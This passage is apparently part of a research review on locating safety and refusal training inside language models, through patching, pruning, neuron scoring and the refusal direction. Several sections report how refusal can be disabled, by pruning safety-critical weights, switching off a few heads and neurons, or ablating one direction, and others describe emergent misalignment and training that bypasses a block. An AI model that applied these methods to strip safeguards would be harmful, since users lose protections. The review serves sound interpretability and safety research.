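Chaudhury (2025) used patching in *Alignment Is Localized* to argue that preference training acts through a narrow band of middle layers. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, then copied one layer's hidden states from the instruct model into the base model and measured the difference again.

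Patching the middle layers most increased the preference for the better answer, while patching early or late layers had little effect. Patching in random noise or the base model's own states had almost no effect. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the size of the effect from how far apart the two models' states were at each layer. Of the 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient.

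This is weak evidence that alignment is in layer 8. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain from patching. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers of a transformer usually have closely related states. With only 80 examples, LASSO could have selected another middle layer if the sample had been slightly different.

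The weak effect of the late layers is also hard to explain. If Chaudhury had copied the full stream at every position, the last layers should have transferred nearly all of the difference, as in the five-layer example. The intervention may have replaced less, but the paper does not specify which positions it covered.

Chaudhury also copied only the four strongest components of the layer 9 hidden states and got an effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states, and takes this as a sign that alignment is low-rank. However, the four components' share of the variance is about 15% in the text but 0.986 in the table. The instruct model is also described as supervised fine-tuned in one place and labeled DPO in another. Chaudhury tested only one pair of small models and did not measure refusal separately, so the results are at most a reason to look at the middle layers of other models.

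### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

A change to a late layer may be useless without the changes training made to earlier layers. In the two-weight model from the first section, suppose training raises the first weight from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 1 to 2. The change to the second weight raises the result by 0.5 (from 0.5 to 1.0) when the first weight is the trained one, but by only 0.2 (from 0.2 to 0.4) when the first weight is the base model's.

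Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, applied this test to real models. Let Y(early, late) be the tuned model's preferred next token's logit minus the base model's, for a hybrid with the given early and late layers. With B for base and D for the tuned descendant, the dependence on earlier layers is

C = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)]

In the toy model, C is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If C is near 0, the late layers work about equally well on either model's early state.

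Zhou swapped roughly the last 40% of the layers between base and instruct models in five pairs, using prompts that covered conversation, formatting and safety. The instruct model's late layers raised its preferred token by 2.44 logits when they followed its own early layers, but by only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. Researchers who patched only the instruct model would have seen the larger number and could have concluded that late layers carry most of the change by themselves.

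Not every fine-tuned model shows this dependence. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a model trained for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B, added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed their own. Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers. In each pair, one model learned to choose the answer's format from an ordinary instruction, and the other from an invented code word. Learning the code words increased C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

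How much late layers depend on early ones thus varies with what the model has to learn to recognise, even if its answers are the same. Late layers might be fairly independent of early ones after refusal training on familiar kinds of harmful request, but not after training on unfamiliar kinds. Zhou's average combines all three kinds of prompt, so it can't show whether this is true of refusal.

### About 5% of neurons

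A full hidden state mixes the outputs of many components. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) patched individual MLP neurons instead. They first trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on general conversations with supervised fine-tuning, then on preferences for harmless answers with DPO. To choose the neurons, they had a model write answers and compared each neuron's activations on that text before and after DPO. A neuron's score is the root mean square of the difference over the generated tokens.

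The researchers then patched the top-ranked neurons during generation. Before each new token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied the activations of those neurons into the model without DPO. This tests whole answers, which measuring only the first word can't do. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores.

About 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered most of DPO's effect. Chen and colleagues put the recovery at over 90%. The share of the gap that patching closed is lower in some cases:

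| Model | Before DPO | 20,000 neurons patched | After DPO | Gap closed on BeaverTails | Gap closed on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 71% |

The scores are for BeaverTails, which, like HarmBench, is a test set of harmful questions. Patching the same neurons into the original base models closed about two-thirds of the gap on BeaverTails. The choice of neurons matters, because patching an equal number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same ranking, with overlaps above 95%.

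However, the experiment couldn't have found safety changes in the attention weights, because Chen and colleagues trained only the MLP modules. They used (IA)³, a method that multiplies activations by learned factors, because it keeps each neuron's meaning fixed. This makes the comparison cleaner but doesn't show what full fine-tuning would do.

The 20,000 neurons are enough to carry safe behaviour during a run, but training may not have changed all of them, because a patched neuron's activity also reflects changes earlier in the network.

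These neurons are not specific to safety either. The researchers repeated DPO with preferences for helpful answers and found that it changed many of the same neurons. In Llama-2, they replaced the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons in the safety-trained model with those from the helpfulness-trained model, which raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 points and its harm score by 9.7. The same neurons can evidently support either goal, depending on how active they are. The researchers also projected the neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing recognisably about safety.

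### Copying weights instead of activity

Weight patching copies only a component's weights, and the hybrid model then computes its own activations, so the patch doesn't import upstream changes. The restoration score works as before. In the five-layer example, patching weights would have an effect only at layer 2, even though patching the hidden state after layer 4 would restore refusal.

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in *Weight Patching*, which studies instruction following rather than refusal. They used pairs of base and instruct Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. For each task, they found a direction in the residual stream that separated prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it. They set m in the restoration formula to the cosine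 similarity between the model's state and this direction.

For an MLP neuron, they copied its columns in the gate and up matrices and its row in the down matrix. For an attention head, they copied only its parts of the query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same keys and values. The test therefore doesn't measure changes to the key and value matrices, so it may understate the importance of attention.

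On the capital-letters task, the two methods identified mostly different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in shallow layers. Removing a few of the middle heads badly hurt performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little, while restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. In the instruct model, the important heads also attended more to the words of the instruction.

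Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons supply the signal, middle heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into output. To test the connection, they traced which neurons fed the 20 most important heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had also identified about 35% of these neurons on average. Refusal could have the same organisation, since it too requires a model to detect something in the prompt and act on it later. But the neurons that mattered differed between instruction tasks, so the particular layers may not be the same for refusal.

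The neuron results for larger models rely on an approximation. Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 1.8 million seconds, or 20 days. A gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 80% matched.

Weight patching can also miss components that work only together. *Localizing Safety Alignment* transplanted aligned weights and found that adding another aligned block to a hybrid model could make it refuse fewer malicious prompts. A selected subset of MLP blocks could also outperform all the MLP weights together. A single block's score therefore poorly predicts what the block will contribute alongside others, and adding up such scores does not give each layer's share of safety training.

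### The gate projection

In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat an unethical prompt, corrupted its hidden states and restored them one at a time. The middle MLP layers had the largest effect on the aligned answer, and within those layers the gate projection stood out.

Luo and colleagues then searched an aligned model for the smallest set of these components that, when transferred to a related model, made it answer a few unethical questions safely. Transferring the set changed at most 8.11% of a model's parameters. They tested this on 17 models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma families with 128 harmful prompts, and reported that the share of safe answers rose by an average of 14.42 percentage points.

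The gains were very uneven, and nine of the 17 models gained less than 9 points. One Mistral model became less safe. Gemma-2B had the largest gain, from 22.05% to 73.44%, but its MMLU score fell from 33.57% to 24.80%, about what guessing would give, so some of its apparent safety may have come from damage to the model.

Other experiments support the gate and up matrices together better than the gate alone. Sun and colleagues restored the most instruction following when they selected neurons by both matrices, and selecting by up alone worked better than by gate alone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also got better refusal adapters from the up matrix. The down matrix did poorly in both comparisons.

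#### How the corruption method and the metric change the answer

Luo and colleagues' tracing compares a normal run with a corrupted run of the same model, so its result can depend on how that run is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on factual recall. To corrupt the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added random noise to the name's embedding or replaced the name with "The Colosseum". They then restored MLP activations from the original prompt and checked whether the model again predicted "Paris".

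In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible when the name was replaced instead. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, and they recommend replacing words instead. Luo and colleagues adapted the tracing method that had produced the original peak for facts, so the concentration they found in the middle MLP layers needs to be checked with realistic replacement prompts.

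The choice of metric also affects the results. Earlier work had identified three main attention heads that copy the right name to the output when GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a name. When they corrupted the input with noise, Zhang and Nanda found none of these heads by measuring the probability of the right name, and one by measuring its logit minus that of the wrong name. They recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once also gave sharper peaks than adding up the effects of single layers.

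Patching between checkpoints needs no corrupted prompt, since both models can run on the same prompt. But researchers still have to choose a metric, and the studies here use very different ones, which alone could make their layer maps differ. Zhou compares two next tokens, Chaudhury compares complete answers written in advance, Sun and colleagues measure similarity to a direction, and Chen and colleagues score newly generated answers for safety.

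### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing harmful requests either because it no longer recognises harm or because it no longer acts on what it recognises. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used probes to try to tell these two causes apart. They fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct models on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no harmful content. After fine-tuning, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

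A probe that classified requests as harmful or harmless still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models after fine-tuning. A second probe used the same kind of hidden state to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Before fine-tuning, in the layers that the researchers later identified as important for safety, this probe did better than always predicting the more common outcome. After fine-tuning, it did no better than that baseline at any layer.

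To find those layers, Zhu and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the states for harmful prompts had moved more in layers 20 to 26, and the ratio of harmful to harmless movement peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. The change was most specific to harmful requests in these layers, but the refuse-or-comply signal was also lost in other layers.

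The result could mean that the models lost the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. But the training data also taught them to reason at length, so they may now decide whether to comply only after some reasoning. In that case, a probe on an earlier state would fail even if the later decision worked normally. The fine-tuned models still did not fulfil most harmful requests, so something in them continued to produce safe responses.

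Zhu and colleagues also added a training penalty for moving away from refusal in the located layers. This helped, but the movement could reappear in other layers, and they then had to extend the penalty. Several layers can evidently produce the same loss of safety. The same reasoning data did not cause this loss in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or in small Gemma and Ministral models.

### Misaligned models as a test case

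These methods would be easier to judge if researchers knew in advance where training had changed the model. Researchers can arrange this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated topics. If they train only an adapter on the MLP down-projection matrices, the weight change must be in those matrices.

One exploratory experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an adapter described in this way. The original model gave safe answers to 30 of 36 medical questions, and the misaligned model to 3. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 from the original model into the misaligned one nevertheless raised its safe answers to 27. If the attention weights were identical in both models, copying those weights would have done nothing, and the heads' outputs could differ only because earlier MLP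 changes had altered their inputs.

That would be a clean example of activation patching finding components that training never changed, although the adapter's location may be less certain than the description suggests. The search first kept the 200 components, out of 1,008, that the adapter had changed most. The 224 MLP components could have filled all 200 places, so it is hard to see how 17 attention heads were kept if the adapter had changed only MLP weights throughout the network.

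Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report a similar repair in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked the attention heads before layer 23 by how much each moved the original model's state towards a misalignment direction. Three heads, in layers 18 and 21, were among the top five in all three versions. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of answers that a judge rated coherent but misaligned.

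| Harmful training data | Misaligned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter when these models run, although the test used only nine prompts. But the search considered only heads, while the adapters covered both attention and MLP matrices, so the search can't show whether training caused the misalignment by changing those heads or they pass on a signal from the MLP. Haseeb and Tahir make the same point about layer 23, which they chose because the direction was easy to trace there, not because misalignment starts there.

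*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking related features at layer 20. In a model where misalignment had come back, replacing the hidden states of the opening tokens with those from the base model reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at layer 20 or later.

This suggests that training bypassed the block through earlier layers, but the design of the experiment also favours those layers. Later tokens attend to the opening tokens through their keys and values at every layer. A patch at layer 5 can change these keys and values from layer 6 upwards, while a patch at layer 25 leaves most of them unchanged. Copying the base model's weights into one layer at a time would avoid this bias.

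## Removing or scaling parts of an aligned model

Some experiments need only the aligned model. Researchers remove some of its weights, weaken or strengthen a layer, or calculate how sensitive refusal is to a small change in each weight. These experiments show what refusal depends on when the model runs.

### Pruning the weights that matter for refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did an influential early experiment of this kind on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They borrowed their tools from pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights that contribute little. One pruning score, SNIP, estimates how much the loss L would change if a weight w became zero:

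SNIP(w) = |w × ∂L/∂w|

Here L is low when the model assigns high probability to refusing harmful requests. A weight scores highly if it is large and refusal is sensitive to it.

Removing the highest-scoring weights from the 7-billion-parameter model ended its refusals but also damaged its general abilities. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, slightly below the score of about 0.375 expected from guessing.

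Wei and colleagues scored each weight for its importance to safety and to ordinary instructions, then set aside the weights that ranked highly for both. Removing the remaining weights that ranked highly for safety, less than 3% of all weights, raised the success rate of attacks to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5. When they removed output directions of each matrix instead of single weights, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 directions (about 2.5%) was enough to get a similar result.

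These results suggested that refusal is partly separable from general ability, but the measures were loose. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the model had lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. The researchers also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was incoherent. The 3% figure applies to these measures and to one family of models from 2023.

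The weights that ranked highest for safety and for general ability overlapped less in the MLP modules than in the attention modules. The two functions are therefore easier to separate in the MLP modules, but this doesn't mean those modules contribute more to refusals.

Wei and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general accuracy, removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did. Information about harm is evidently available in many parts of the model that refusal doesn't depend on.

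### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, changed both parts of the SNIP formula. Instead of the loss on prepared refusals, they used a safety score S for the answers that the model itself writes to harmful requests. A separate judge model, Llama Guard 3, estimates the probability that each answer is safe, and S is the average. The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a weight is

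ESI(w) = |σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|

The gradient ∂S/∂w measures how fast the safety score changes as the weight changes. The standard deviation σ(w) represents how far the weight is likely to move. A single weight in one checkpoint has only one value, so σ must be computed over a group of weights, presumably those in the same matrix.

The gradient is hard to calculate because a model outputs separate tokens. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every token the same, so the judge's score doesn't change. Qi, Wu and colleagues replaced each chosen token with a weighted blend of possible tokens, which changes smoothly with the model's weights, and passed the blend to the judge.

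The choice between w and σ can reverse a ranking. Suppose two weights belong to a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, and both methods use the same gradient:

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Value × gradient | σ × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 50 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Setting weight B to zero has a larger effect than setting weight A to zero, because A is already nearly zero. But A has the larger effect when each weight is changed by a typical amount.

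To check the ranking, the researchers added random noise to the top 1% of weights and measured how often the model fully complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test:

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

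The ESI weights clearly matter for safety. GPT-4o judged the answers, and only full compliance counted, so incoherent answers can't explain the result. The comparison with SNIP is less fair, because ESI is designed to predict the effect of changes like noise, whereas SNIP predicts the effect of deleting a weight.

Training only the high-scoring weights is also an effective way to add refusal. When Qi, Wu and colleagues trained the top-scoring 1% of weights in the base version of Llama 3 8B, compliance on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2% or 9.1% (the paper gives both figures). Training a random 1% left compliance above 32%.

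#### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

The location of these weights differed between dense and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. In an MoE model, each layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and about 47 billion parameters, but uses only about 13 billion for any one token.

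Qi, Wu and colleagues found many safety-critical weights in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers in dense models. In MoE models, they found the most critical weights in the MLP experts of the late layers.

The comparison between layers uses the sum of the ESI of all the weights in each layer. A sum favours parts with more weights, and the experts hold most of the weights in an MoE model. That could help explain why the experts stand out, but not why those in late layers do, since each layer has the same number of experts.

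Size can't explain the influence of the value matrices either. In Llama 3 8B, a value matrix has about 4.2 million weights, one-fourteenth as many as an MLP matrix. A more likely explanation is that four attention heads share each set of values, so changing one value weight affects the output of all four. This would make value weights influential for most tasks, including refusal.

### Weakening or strengthening one layer

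*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding harmless-looking training examples that weaken a model's safety. The method compares examples by their hidden states at one layer, so the researchers first looked for the layer where refusal was most sensitive.

They multiplied all seven matrices of a layer by 0.9 or 1.1, and in a second test by 0.8 or 1.2, and left the other layers alone. They then counted refusals on 110 harmless requests that use dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill time". Aligned models sometimes refuse such requests by mistake, and the number of mistakes changes easily. The sensitivity of a layer is

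k = (refusals when strengthened − refusals when weakened) / α

where α is 0.1 or 0.2, whichever gives the larger value.

In Llama 3 8B, the 13th layer was the most sensitive, with k = 370. Strengthening this layer therefore produced either 37 or 74 more refusals than weakening it, depending on which α gave the maximum. The most sensitive layer was also the 13th in Llama 3.1, but the 16th in Mistral-v0.2, the 18th in Qwen2.5, the 21st in Phi-3-mini and the 25th in Qwen2. (The study seems to number layers from 0.) Peak sensitivity was much lower in some models, with a k of only 140 in Mistral.

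Changing each matrix by 10% or 20% can change a layer's output by more than that, because the matrices' effects multiply. Scaling the value and output matrices by 1.1 each raises an attention head's output by 21%, even if the head attends to the same tokens. Scaling the MLP's up, gate and down matrices by 1.1 raises a strongly active neuron's contribution by about 33%, and scaling them by 0.8 cuts it by about half. The researchers found that many layers behaved erratically when α exceeded 0.2, so the test may already have been close to disrupting the model in general.

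They tested only layers from the 11th onwards, arguing that earlier layers don't represent safety. The result therefore can't rule out a role for the early layers, where Kasliwal and colleagues found most of their refusal channels in a related Llama model.

The filtering task provides some support for layer 13. Li, Li and colleagues used each layer from 11 to 31 to pick the 1,000 ordinary training examples most likely to damage safety. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the examples picked with layer 13 damaged its safety the most. The hidden states at this layer are evidently informative about refusal, but they include everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

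#### An attempt to repeat the layer search

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce SafeLayer, the earlier method that this test builds on. SafeLayer scales a block of neighbouring layers and extends it one layer at a time until the effect on refusals peaks.

In tests of SafeLayer with ten different sets of harmful prompts, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests began to separate at about the same depth in each model. But the researchers couldn't reproduce SafeLayer's exact boundaries. In Llama 3, refusals peaked when the block ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set of harmless prompts. In Llama 2, the peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29.

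These results don't directly contradict Li, Li and colleagues, who scaled one layer at a time, but they suggest that a different layer could have been the most sensitive with a different set of 110 prompts. There is much stronger evidence that the middle layers matter than that any particular one does.

### SafeSeek: learning what to remove

Scoring weights or testing layers one at a time can miss parts that work together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for whole combinations. They gave each attention head and each neuron an on-off switch and learned the settings by gradient descent. A neuron here is any single output of a weight matrix, which is broader than the usual definition. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so during training they used the gradient of a smooth function in its place.

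The search learned two sets of switches together, one to produce a dense model that kept its general abilities but no longer refused, and the other to isolate a small circuit that could refuse harmful requests on its own. A penalty discouraged overlap between the two and kept the circuit small.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of the attention heads (31 of 1,024) and 0.79% of the neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a test not used to select these heads and neurons, the share rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The MMLU score fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the selected parts also served purposes other than safety.

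The answer changed when Yu and colleagues changed the kind of part they could remove:

| Parts available for removal | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Harmful answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP neurons | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 64.2% |
| Heads only | 8.89% | – | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Neurons only | – | 0.32% | 96.1% | 64.2% |

Removing whole heads damaged general ability more, and refusal less, than removing individual neurons did. Refusal may depend mainly on the MLP, but the neurons-only search also covered the outputs of the attention matrices, so it is equally possible that refusal uses small parts of many heads and that removing a whole head also removes unrelated functions.

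The separate circuit that could refuse on its own contained 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and it gave no harmful answers on either test. This is weak evidence that it carries the model's safety mechanism, because a circuit that refused every request or wrote nonsense would score the same. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is a better test of whether it does what the full model does.

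### Where each method locates refusal

| Study | Model | Parts examined | Measure | Main site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7B and 13B | Single weights and output directions | Answers without a refusal phrase | About 3% of weights or 2.5% of directions; easier to separate from general ability in the MLP |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | Dense models | Single weights, added up by layer | Judge's estimate that an answer is safe | Middle-layer value matrices and MLPs |
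| Qi, Wu and colleagues | MoE models | Single weights, added up by layer | Judge's estimate that an answer is safe | Late-layer MLP experts |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | Whole layers, from the 11th | Refusals of harmless requests | Layer 13 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Mistral-v0.2, Qwen2.5, Phi-3-mini, Qwen2 | Whole layers, from the 11th | Refusals of harmless requests | Layers 16, 18, 21 and 25 |
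| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads and neurons | Harmful answers, by a judge | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons; no single layer named |

Chen and colleagues' safety neurons, about 5% of the MLP neurons, don't belong in this table because finding them required a second checkpoint.

### Why the answers differ

Several of these results are compatible. A single layer can have the largest effect on refusals even if the critical weights are spread over the whole network. Scaling a layer changes all seven of its matrices at once, so the importance of layer 13 is no evidence about whether the value matrices matter.

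The emphasis on value matrices and the emphasis on the MLP may also conflict less than they seem to. ESI does not set aside weights needed for general ability. Wei and colleagues did, and found that safety and general ability overlap most in attention. Value matrices could therefore have a high ESI because they matter for nearly everything the model does. Calculating the same score on ordinary tasks and comparing the two sets of scores would test this.

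The results also depend on which behaviour a study measures. Li, Li and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, while the other studies measured responses to harmful ones. Weakening layer 13 might make a model less likely to refuse a harmless request containing the word "kill" without making it more likely to help with a crime. The layer with the largest effect on one measure may therefore not have the largest effect on the other.

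Counting refusals by matching keywords adds error. Li, Su and colleagues compared this method with a human's judgement of 100 answers from each of four models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.70 for Gemma to 0.93 for Llama 2. A GPT-4 judge's agreement with the human ranged from 0.88 to 0.98.

#### Backup parts

Gradients and deletion can disagree because a gradient describes only very small changes. Gradients and scaling, like single ablations, can also miss a part that has a backup. Suppose two heads each add 1.2 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 1. The total is 2.4, so weakening either head by 10%, or even removing it, would not stop the refusal. The gradient is also close to zero because the signal is far above the threshold.

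When either of two heads can produce refusals alone, a search over combinations can find the pair, but it has to remove both heads to stop the model refusing and keep only one to form the smallest circuit that still refuses. This may be why Yu and colleagues had to remove 3.03% of the heads to end refusal, while a circuit with 0.32% could refuse on its own. It can't be the whole explanation, because for neurons, the share that had to be removed was smaller than the share in the circuit. More than one circuit may be able to produce the same refusals.

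#### Different prompts select different weights

Even with the same method and model, the selected weights depend on the prompts. Li, Su and colleagues ran several methods with ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons selected with all ten sets by the number selected with at least one. A value of 1 would mean that all ten sets led to the same selection.

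| Method | Parts selected | Overlap across ten sets | Overlap without parts used for general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

(Wanda is a pruning score that multiplies the size of a weight by the strength of its input. SafeNeuron ranks neurons by how much removing them changes the model's internal states.)

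Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But their overlap measure is strict, because it divides the number of weights that appear in all ten sets by the number that appear in any of them. If ten sets of 100 weights have 80 in common and the other 20 in each set appear nowhere else, the overlap is 80/280, or about 0.29. An overlap of 0.29 could therefore mean that the sets share as much as 80% of their weights, or as little as about 31% if each remaining weight appears in nine of the ten sets. Random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no overlap, so the methods are finding something consistent.

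The drop in the last column counts more against the idea of a separate safety region. Much of the stable part consists of weights that also matter for ordinary instructions, and the set left after removing them varies more with the prompts.

Nine of the ten sets also came from the same source, which probably makes the overlap higher than it would be across unrelated sources. In one test of SafeNeuron on Llama 3, adding the last of these nine sets reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the set from the other source last reduced it by 23.7%. Which weights are identified as safety-critical therefore depends partly on the prompts researchers used to find them.

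### Necessary parts that safety training may not have changed

Even if experiments that remove or scale parts of a model always identified the same parts as necessary for refusal, they would not show which parts safety training changed. Refusing a harmful request requires understanding it, so refusal depends on many parts that pretraining built for understanding language. Excluding the weights used for general ability removes some of these parts from the results, but not a part that pretraining built specifically to recognise violence or crime.

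Qi, Wu and colleagues calculated ESI for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which they describe as having had no explicit safety alignment. Even so, the model did not fully comply with nearly half of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding noise to the 1% of weights with the highest ESI raised full compliance from 55.1% to 78.5%, while adding noise to a random 1% had no effect. ESI can therefore identify safety-critical weights even in a model that has had no separate safety stage.

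Some critical weights in an aligned model may also date from pretraining. In Chen and colleagues' PreSafe experiment, safety training changed the attention matrices relatively little. If value matrices are still critical in such models, refusal may depend on attention weights that training hardly touched. Combining results from different models cannot confirm this, but calculating both ESI and ΔW for the same pair of checkpoints would show how closely the two measures agree.

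## Does the base model already contain what refusal uses?

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining and usually changes the weights only slightly, so it may not need to teach the model much that is new. To predict text well, a base model has to learn which acts people consider harmful and how people turn down requests. Safety training might then only have to connect these two kinds of knowledge.

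Safety fine-tuning may build parts that the base model lacks, since refusing reliably is different from predicting a refusal. A base model may continue a dialogue with a refusal because the character would refuse, and a slightly different prompt can bring out a different character. A chat model refuses across many phrasings, often within a chat template that its base model rarely encountered. Jain and colleagues also found that safety updates write mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used.

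### Three changes that produce the same refusal

Suppose a base model represents harm in a request as a signal of strength 1. A later module multiplies it by 0.4 to produce a refusal signal, and the model refuses if that signal reaches 1. The refusal signal is only 0.4, so the base model complies. Training could make it refuse by adding a second feature that detects harm, strengthening the connection between harm and refusal, or lowering the refusal threshold.

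| Model | Existing harm signal | Strength of connection | Added by new detector | Refusal signal | Threshold | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| New feature | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| New connection | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| New threshold | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

The harm signal is the same in every row, so finding it in a base model does not rule out any of these changes. Experiments also have to test the later steps.

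### The refusal direction in base and chat models

Much of the evidence concerns the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compute it at a given layer and token position as

r = (mean state on harmful instructions) − (mean state on harmless instructions)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed a vector, r, by subtracting a chat model's mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones. It did this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding r made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the residual stream stopped most refusals of harmful ones. In Llama 3 8B Instruct,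 removing r cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1% and barely changed general test scores.

To find out whether the refusal direction dates from pretraining, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They measured the cosine similarity between each hidden state and the chat model's refusal direction. Similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the chat models and the base models. They concluded that safety training repurposes a representation that already exists.

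This is good evidence that the base model has a relevant feature, but the feature may not be refusal. The two sets of instructions differ in subject matter, so a direction for danger or crime would separate them just as well. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger". Probes can also distinguish harmful from harmless requests in base models. Neither result shows that a base model uses this information.

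### Base models that already refuse

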